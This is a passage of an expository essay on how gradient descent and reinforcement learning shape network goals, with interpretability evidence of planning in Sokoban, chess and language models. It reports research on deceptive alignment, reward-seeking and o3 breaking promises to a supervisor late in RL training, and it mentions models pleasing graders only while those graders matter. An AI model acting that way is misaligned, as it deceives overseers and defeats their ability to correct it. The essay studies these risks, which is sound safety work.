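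A network with two weights is enough to show how this affects goals. It plays a game in which the player has to reach a coin. The input c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and the input e does the same for the exit. The output is w₁c + w₂e. A positive output moves the player right and a negative one moves it left. In every training level both the coin and the exit are on the right and the correct output is 1, so the loss is

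(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

If both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each weight rises by 0.2, then 0.12, then 0.072, and both approach 0.5. The loss is zero there and at every other pair of weights that adds up to 1. The table shows what happens from three starting points when the coin is on the left and the exit is still on the right.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights | Output with the coin on the left |
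|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.3 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.6, towards the coin |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, no preference |
| −0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, towards the exit |

Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The starting point therefore determines which of the perfect networks training finds.

The strength of the inputs matters too. If the exit gives a signal twice as strong, so that e is 2, its weight grows twice as fast. Starting from zero, the weights end at 0.2 and 0.4, and the player goes to the exit when the coin is on the left. Of all the pairs of weights that fit the training levels, this one has the smallest sum of squares. Larger networks have a similar but less exact bias, and tend to fit simple functions even when the loss doesn't reward simplicity. Programmers often strengthen this bias by adding a penalty for large weights, as AlphaGo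 Zero's programmers did.

The step size limits where gradient descent can settle. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at zero, the two-weight network keeps overshooting, and the sum of its weights alternates between 0 and 2 forever. In general, the steeper the sides of a valley in the loss, the smaller the steps must be to stay in it. Training also usually measures the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step. The resulting noise can push the weights out of a narrow valley, much as a high temperature does in annealing.

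Better data can remove the ambiguity. If 2% of the training levels have the coin on the left, where the correct output is −1, only the weights 1 and 0 fit every level. Starting from weights of −0.3 and 0.3, the network almost eliminates its error on the common levels within ten training steps, but it takes 59 steps to start moving towards a coin on the left. If training stopped after 50 steps, the network would make the right move in 98% of levels and head for the exit in the rest.

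### Reinforcement learning scores only what the network tries

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives rewards instead of copying correct outputs. Gradient steps make the actions that earned more than average more likely, so the network itself generates the candidates that training selects from. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this to motivations, since the reward can score only the motivations that the network explores.

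Suppose a network uses strategy A in 20% of its attempts, strategy B in 10%, and a useless strategy in the other 70%. A and B each earn a reward of 1 and the useless one earns 0. The network keeps a score for each strategy and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A standard update changes the score of strategy i, on average, in proportion to

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

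where pᵢ is the strategy's probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. At first r̄ is 0.3, so A's score rises twice as fast as B's. If the steps are small, the network uses A about 14 times as often as B by the time the useless strategy has fallen to 1% of attempts. A and B earned the same reward throughout.

Chance can have a similar effect. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models claimed to have human-like feelings, some sounded like party loyalists, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Half the runs used a different wording of the rating question, but models trained with the same wording also diverged.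 Training against a fixed test would probably vary less, because a reward that the model sets for itself constrains it unusually little.

### The argument for learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard argument that training might produce a network that searches. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A network can therefore have a low loss without being an optimiser.

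Their argument starts from varied tasks. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Let training supply P bits in total and let there be N tasks, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend its effort on tuning the network for each task separately, or on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it meets a task. If building such a network costs f(x) bits, the total applied to each task is

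(P − f(x)) / N + x.

All N tasks have to share the tuning, but the network can use its whole search on whichever task it faces. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Number of tasks, N | Best amount of search, x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In a toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, search adds almost nothing when there are ten tasks, but when there are a thousand, it is best to use all of the training to build the search. They say the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that tasks have nothing in common. When tasks are related, a habit that helps in a hundred of them needs tuning only once.

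The next premise is that search is compact. A table with a route for every layout of walls, start and goal on the 5 by 5 grid would need up to 20 billion entries, while breadth-first search takes a few dozen lines of code. If training tends to produce simple networks, it may produce one that searches rather than one that stores the table. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could happen even with a single training maze, if the list of turns through it is longer than a general method for solving mazes.

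Training must also be able to produce a network that searches through a series of small improvements to a network that doesn't. Half a search procedure may be no better than none, in which case gradient descent may never reach a complete one. This seems the weakest point in the argument, and Hubinger and colleagues recognise the problem. They also list conditions that would make search less likely, such as a penalty on computing time, a lack of memory for intermediate results, and a search procedure that programmers have already built in. In 2019, they thought most networks were collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computing power on training a network than on running it.

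### An objective that fits the training data

If training does find a learned optimiser, the network's internal objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches. Training looks for the weights θ whose policy π_θ gets the highest score on the training objective:

θ* = arg max O_training(π_θ).

The network uses its weights to look for the policy that scores best on its own objective:

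π_θ = arg max O_internal(π).

The internal objective affects training only through the policy it produces. The builder of the three grid programs likewise kept all three because they made the same six moves, although each tested for something different.

In one of their examples, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp, but a network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. The data contain a clue, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training cannot use it to choose between the networks while they act identically.

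A substitute objective can be an advantage because it saves calculation. A child who valued only the spread of its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its chances of having children twenty years later. Wanting to avoid pain is quicker. Similarly, a cleaning robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner would clean floors well in training, but might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A penalty on computing time therefore discourages search, but favours substitutes that are quick to calculate in any network that searches anyway.

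Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the task of making a network's own objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate task of making the training objective match what people want. In the extreme case of inner misalignment, which they call deceptive alignment, a network learns what the training objective is and satisfies it only as a means to some other end.

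The best-known example of a network learning a substitute for the intended goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes it as the right output for the wrong reason. The programmers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, still jumping skilfully over obstacles.

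The coin was not the agent's goal under the working definition, because moving it did not change where the agent went. Reaching the right-hand end of the level describes the behaviour better as a goal. But a simple rule that needs no search, such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", would produce the same behaviour. Putting the end of a level on the left would help to show whether the agent was pursuing the end or following such a rule.

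### The case for heuristics without a goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues against assuming that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that want reward. During training, reward determines how the weights change, but it need not be represented anywhere in the network. The formula w₁c + w₂e, for instance, contains no term for reward.

According to Turner, a reward strengthens the computation that led to the rewarded action, in the kind of situation where the action occurred. In his example, which Betley (2026) quotes in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, a robot has a rule to grab trash when a trash detector becomes active near the centre of its view. More training might give the robot thousands of such rules, each tied to its own context. The robot would pursue reward itself only if it had a computation that represented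 reward and produced actions that earned more than the existing rules do.

The same account explains why an agent might never seize control of its own reward. If it has never pressed a button that sets its reward to the maximum, training has never strengthened its tendency to do so. An agent that could foresee the consequences might avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the agent pursues afterwards.

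The view also fits what we know about local search. A rule for grabbing trash improves the score as soon as it exists, as does each rule after it, so gradient descent can add them one by one. KataGo also supports the view, since it seems to have learned a separate defence against each ring attack.

A system can also generalise badly without any internal search. Højmark and colleagues mention a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but instead learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. It had no plans and took no actions. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points. It earned a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, but had no concept of reward.

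These are strong objections to treating every strange behaviour as evidence of a hidden goal, but they do not refute the argument about learned optimisers, which concerns what training might find when tasks become varied enough. In a new situation, a collection of rules will tend to fail clumsily if none of them applies, whereas a network that searches could find an effective new way to achieve the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search makes a system pursue a coherent objective, but they were not sure that it is necessary or sufficient.

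### What a competent agent must know

An agent that is good at many different tasks must know at least a certain amount about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can question such an agent can recover a model of its environment from the answers. This model gives the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation.

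The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, that its probabilities never change, and that some series of actions leads from any situation to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the situation fully and doesn't act at random. A user gives the agent goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and can also offer it a choice between such sequences. The last assumption is that, for every goal of this kind, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

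The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that the command "forward" works with probability 0.7, and we want to learn this number from the robot. We give it a goal it can achieve either by pressing button A and then having "forward" work at most k times in the next ten attempts, or by pressing button B and having it work more than k times. The robot must choose a button before the attempts begin, so a competent robot presses the one for the more likely result.

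| k | Works at most k times | Works more than k times | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

The robot switches from B to A when k is 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. A less competent robot gives a rougher estimate. If δ is 0.4, it may press B when k is 7, because 38% is just over 60% of 62%. It must still switch by k = 8, so the estimate is 0.8 at worst.

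Longer sequences of sub-goals give more precise estimates. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for sequences of 10,001. An agent that can handle the longer sequences must have a model accurate to about 0.02 even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the true probability is 0.001, the error for sequences of 101 sub-goals can be nearly 0.005, almost five times that probability. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on trained agents that did not meet the competence assumption, and the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

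This does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. To choose the best single step, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Its choices therefore show how it ranks the actions, but not the probability that each would work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This is because, in the example, a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, whatever the probabilities were, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

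Richens and colleagues present the result as an answer to Rodney Brooks's case against internal models. Brooks's robot Herbert had only one task, collecting cans, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. But the theorem suggests that Herbert's design could not be extended to an agent that carries out long and varied instructions well.

But an agent can have a world model in this sense without searching, because the theorem only concerns information that an outsider can extract from the agent's choices. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information without comparing any plans. We also can't infer what an agent wants from the theorem, because the user supplies the goals. The result does make one step of Hubinger and colleagues' argument a little easier, because if a network needs an accurate model anyway, training has already built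 one of the parts that a planner would use.

### Do language models learn to seek reward?

The boat-racing agent could not pursue reward because it had no concept of reward. Developers train language models on text about reinforcement learning, and on many tasks that a program or another model grades. Such a model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking need not involve cheating. In one of Meinke's examples, a model considers writing code that merely fools the tests, but does the job properly because it suspects that a grader would notice.

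A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal may act identically in training, so a test has to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve claims placed in its prompt or recognise a test.

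The group applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
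|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second condition. Both sets of documents discuss honesty and finishing tasks, so comparing opposite beliefs also rules out the simpler explanation that reading about a behaviour makes a model more likely to produce it. The documents did seem to make honesty more prominent overall, since the early version broke its promise much less often with either set than it had before.

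The same trend appeared with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preference changed much less. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

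Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. For a model that another group had trained to cheat on tests, the method measured a shift of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the trend comes from a single training run and its strength varied between tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it does not contradict the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement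 learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, compares reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about reward, with local skills that help in only one environment. Each environment where reward-seeking helps can also strengthen it in the others. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 999, and each environment multiplies those odds by about 1.1 in each round of training. With one environment, reward-seeking takes 70 rounds to become the more common habit, and local skills may catch up before then and remove its advantage. With 20 environments, each of which has half as much effect on every other environment as on itself, it takes seven rounds.

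The model depends on two uncertain assumptions, that reasoning about reward gives an advantage at first and that the habit transfers well. A network could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation, and it would then gain nothing by reasoning about reward. One commenter objected that such reasoning uses resources and would not be worth learning if it worked only by drawing on the local skills.

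Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They propose using such measurements to check arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

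If more varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, the remedy for CoinRun may not prevent it. Moving the coin in some training levels separates it from the right-hand end, so the agent has to learn which of the two matters. But if the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, adding environments cannot separate the intended goal from the grader's approval. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well in the new environments as in the old ones, and where the grader makes mistakes, it scores better than a model that does what the developers meant.

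Goals other than reward would also survive this selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible, and that they carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another aim, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The two would behave alike while a grader was watching, but the second would have no reason to please graders that could no longer affect it.

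## Planning found inside trained networks, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a network that searches, but they had no clear example. Researchers have since found planning inside networks that play Sokoban and chess, and signs of it in some language models, although nobody programmed these networks to plan. The researchers had to study the networks' internal activity because behaviour often doesn't show how a network chose its actions.

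### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott measures how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it pursues a certain score. The prediction comes from a model agent that chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the score it can expect from that action. The number β describes how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action. We choose the β that predicts the system best and calculate

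average of log P(a) − log(1/n),

where P(a) is the probability that the model agent gave to the action the system actually took, and n is the number of possible actions. The second term is what we would get by guessing blindly.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The score is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is about 0.69. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a blind guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

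| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest possible score, because always avoiding it is as unlikely to happen by accident as always reaching it. The measure is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. It can be higher when there are more decisions, so we can't directly compare scores from a short task and a long one.

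In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has towards a goal, and try to separate a lack of willingness from a lack of ability. For example, a model may be able to measure blocks accurately when asked only to do that, and to pick the tallest from a list of heights. If it guesses the heights when asked to find the tallest block, it is not using its ability to measure. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

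Neither method can distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. In the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" lead to the same moves, so MacDermott's measure would be the same for both. A table of stored answers could also do as well as a planner. If an ability never shows in a model's behaviour, even in a test designed to reveal it, Everitt and colleagues' method would treat it as missing.

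Researchers have three main ways to look further, all of which use the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Probing means training a small separate program to read some fact, such as a future move, from the activations. Ablation means removing some activations, usually by setting them to zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do. Activation patching means replacing some activations with those from a slightly different input and seeing how the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, while ablation and patching test whether the network uses it.

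### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on levels with four boxes. They gave it no search procedure or model of the rules, but its memory had a place for each square of the grid, and it ran its three layers three times before every move.

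After a billion training steps, the Guez network solved 99% of new levels, while a network designed to imitate a planning algorithm solved 56%. The Guez network also performed well on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained with only four. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board did not change during those steps, so the gain must have come from the extra computation.

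Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe had 160 weights and read only the 32 activations that one layer stores for that square, so it could hardly have been solving the puzzle itself. Similar probes that read the board instead of the activations did much worse.

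Together, the predictions formed arrows from the boxes to the targets. The arrows changed as the network computed. In one level, a short route appeared, but it was blocked and a longer one replaced it. In another, the network changed which target a box would go to. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before its first move.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers then altered its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and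 pushed the box along it in 80.6%. Adding random patterns of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, but in the examples they examined, the rest of it then appeared in the network's plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) traces when this ability develops. Extra time to think began to help within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without extra time.

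### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. The network's memory holds 96 numbers for each square, and each of these, taken across the whole board, is called a channel. They found that 59 of the channels record future paths. For example, a high value in one channel means that a box on that square will go right.

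In a simplified corridor, a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 8, so the plan has to mark squares 1 to 7 with "right". The network first marks squares by important objects, here square 1 at the box and square 7 next to the target. Other weights then copy each mark to the next square. If each round adds one square from each end, the network marks squares 2 and 6, then 3 and 5, and the two halves meet at square 4 in the third round. Working from the box alone would take six rounds.

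If square 5 has a wall, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend a path also carry this value back along it, erasing the marks on squares 4, 3 and 2. This is a form of pruning, and it lets another route replace the blocked one. When two routes start from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the one with the stronger marks is left.

The researchers tested the path channels by erasing the information they carried over from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels could explain some of the gap, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the share by 41.3%.

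They also tried to make the network take a different action by changing particular channels, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play. The table compares these changes with ones based on earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Network took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the immediate next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the player's own path | 53.2% |
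| Box paths, using probes | 82.5% |
| The player's path, using probes | 20.7% |

The channels for the player's path matter only when the player is not pushing a box, which partly explains their lower score. The probes did worse because they also picked up channels that only correlated with the plan, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network seems to meet the search part of that definition, since it builds possible paths, drops those that fail and chooses between the rest. It is less clear that the network represents an objective. The marks near targets act somewhat like a value function, but they do not reflect a path's length, even though training penalised every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet first.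 The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

The order of generation matters here too. When going down then right is as good as going right then down, the Sokoban network goes down first, because the weights that break ties favour "down". The grid robot went over the top of the wall for a similar reason, but its programmer had chosen the order of its moves, whereas the network learned its preference in training.

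The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so the result was not specific to one training run. The network's design probably helped, because its memory is laid out like the board and it repeats its computation, which suits a procedure that extends paths one square at a time. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other game and one other kind of network, but they say it is still unknown whether networks in general learn to plan.

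### Look-ahead in chess

The network in Leela Chess Zero is a more demanding case, because chess players can't plan just by extending a path across the board. Leela normally uses its network to guide a search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

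They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should be using information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues first used patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that affected this network's move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the original. The effect was unusually large for the square of White's second move. In layer 10, replacing that square's activations was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered square, the most important other square would have lowered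 it only to about 37%.

They also found a part of the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting it to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a 50% probability into less than 18%. Other parts of the network connect squares as a knight, bishop or rook moves, and may help to work out what a piece could do after a future move. In puzzles with a single best line, a probe could predict White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

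This is strong evidence that the network uses information about its own next move when choosing the current one. The researchers chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary games. The tests also followed only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares several lines, and looking ahead along one line would be a more limited ability than search.

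### A solution found and then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues used their 8,648 puzzles, in which the network dropped a correct move partway through its computation, to study whether look-ahead determines the move it plays. The network may have dropped these moves because look-ahead failed, and an earlier layer may have found them only by luck.

They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found much the same pattern. The square of the later move was still important, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the connection in the twelfth layer lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network still looked ahead and gave the correct move some probability, but it chose a different one.

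The researchers then found that early and middle layers tend to favour attacking moves, while later ones put more weight on king safety and limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift was responsible, they altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles, none of which they had used to set the strength of the change. On 10,000 other puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had got wrong and failed 129 that the original had got right.

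A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose look-ahead adds 3 to the score of a sacrifice, and the preference for safety adds 4 to the score of a quiet move. If probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores and there are no other moves, the sacrifice has a probability of 27%. Reducing the safety bonus from 4 to 2 raises this to 73%, although the look-ahead result is the same.

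The network can therefore find these sacrifices by looking ahead and still not play them. An observer can't reliably infer what it sees from its moves alone, or predict its moves just from knowing that it looks ahead. The network also has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

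With the steering change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so the change did more than recover solutions the network had already found. The final layer overrides some brilliant moves, but it also makes the network a far better player overall. When the researchers had the layers play one another, the final layer was rated 2,268 and the one before it 1,670.

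### Do language models plan ahead?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write a rhyming line, it could choose each word as it comes and find a rhyme only at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model began that line, its activations already represented both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

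Nainani, Watts and colleagues turned this idea into a general test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). A model counts as planning for a later word if it represents that word early and the representation affects what it writes before reaching it. To check, they suppress the representation. The model meets the test if the next word changes, at least one word between the next word and the later word changes, and the later word disappears.

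Given the same couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in its activations passed the test. Representations of "habit" affected its output only when the model was about to write the word, and they seemed to combine information about the word's sound with the idea of a compulsion. The model had apparently improvised the rhyme, so a good rhyme alone does not show that a model planned it.

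The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires an instruction containing the number 1, since Python counts from 0. The model represented this 1 before it wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. Without that representation, it closed the bracket early and the program failed. In other tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one word to the next. The version of Gemma not trained to follow instructions also planned, but less successfully, so instruction training seems to have improved an ability the model already had.

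*What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku, so Haiku may not be unique, even though Gemma improvised its rhyme. Nainani and colleagues' test is also rather narrow. It checks for one particular future word, so a model with only a general idea of where a sentence was going might fail it. Nainani and colleagues leave some cases undecided because strong suppression can reduce the output to nonsense.

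### Plans and maps in a language agent

Arghal and colleagues studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to choose a series of moves to reach a goal on a grid, which required more than planning a single word. The model's internal map explained many of its mistakes, but not why it pursued a key that opened nothing. In a further test, the researchers gave it two equally short routes, one of which passed the key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

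They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction to reach the goal. If so, it would resemble the preference for safety in Leela's network, since both would be habits that usually help but can override a better choice. For the language model this is only a conjecture, because nobody has weakened the association and checked whether the model then ignores the key.

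The researchers also used a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. After the reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The map also became harder to read from the activations. The activations seem to have shifted from representing the general layout of the grid to representing the move the model was about to make.

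This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. Simple probes could not read the map well, so the researchers needed more powerful ones, which might compute part of the map themselves instead of reading it from the activations. Changing the activations in a single layer had no clear effect on the model's choices, and patching worked only when they applied it to all the layers together. The decoded map was also incomplete. On average, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one, which suggests the model was using information the probe had missed.

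### A proof that transformers can learn graph search

The Sokoban network shows that training can find a search procedure, but not why training succeeds. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that training must succeed in one simplified case. The task is to find a path through a set of points joined by one-way links. The transformer receives a list of the links and outputs each point it visits.

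The transformer uses depth-first search, as STRIPS largely did. Suppose links lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to the goal, E. The search might visit A, B and D, find a dead end, return through B to A, and then go through C to E. The transformer needs two rules for this. One gives a high score to unvisited points that the current point links to. The other gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived, so the transformer goes back only when it can't move forward.

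Two layers are enough for this. Their required size, measured by how much information each layer can pass on, grows only slightly faster than the number of points, whereas a single layer's would grow with the square of that number. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, finds the two rules and that these rules work on graphs outside the training data. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 points each, the trained model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations.

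More layers allow the transformer to look ahead. If one layer has worked out which points are reachable within four steps, the next can combine these results to find those reachable within eight. For a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, the look-ahead distance is

1 + 2^(k−3).

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 15 | 4,097 |

With three layers, the transformer in the example can detect at A that C leads directly to the goal, so it avoids the detour through B and D. If the goal is beyond the limit, it has to go back to trying routes one after another. The test only shows whether the goal is within range, so the transformer may not take the shortest path.

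The layers also have to become wider as the number of points grows, so the exponential growth with depth does not overcome the combinatorial explosion. In chess each position would be a point, and Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions.

The proof shows that small improvements can lead to a complete search procedure under favourable conditions. The researchers fixed the first layer in advance, started the second from carefully chosen weights, and trained it on examples of depth-first search. The Sokoban network had no such examples and learned only from reward. Ma and Sojoudi also constructed the deeper look-ahead networks by hand, and did not prove that training would find them.

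The transformer records its search in its written output and uses the earlier steps to identify which points it has visited. The Sokoban network instead stores its plan in activations that researchers need special methods to read.

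## Search with language models, 2022 to 2026

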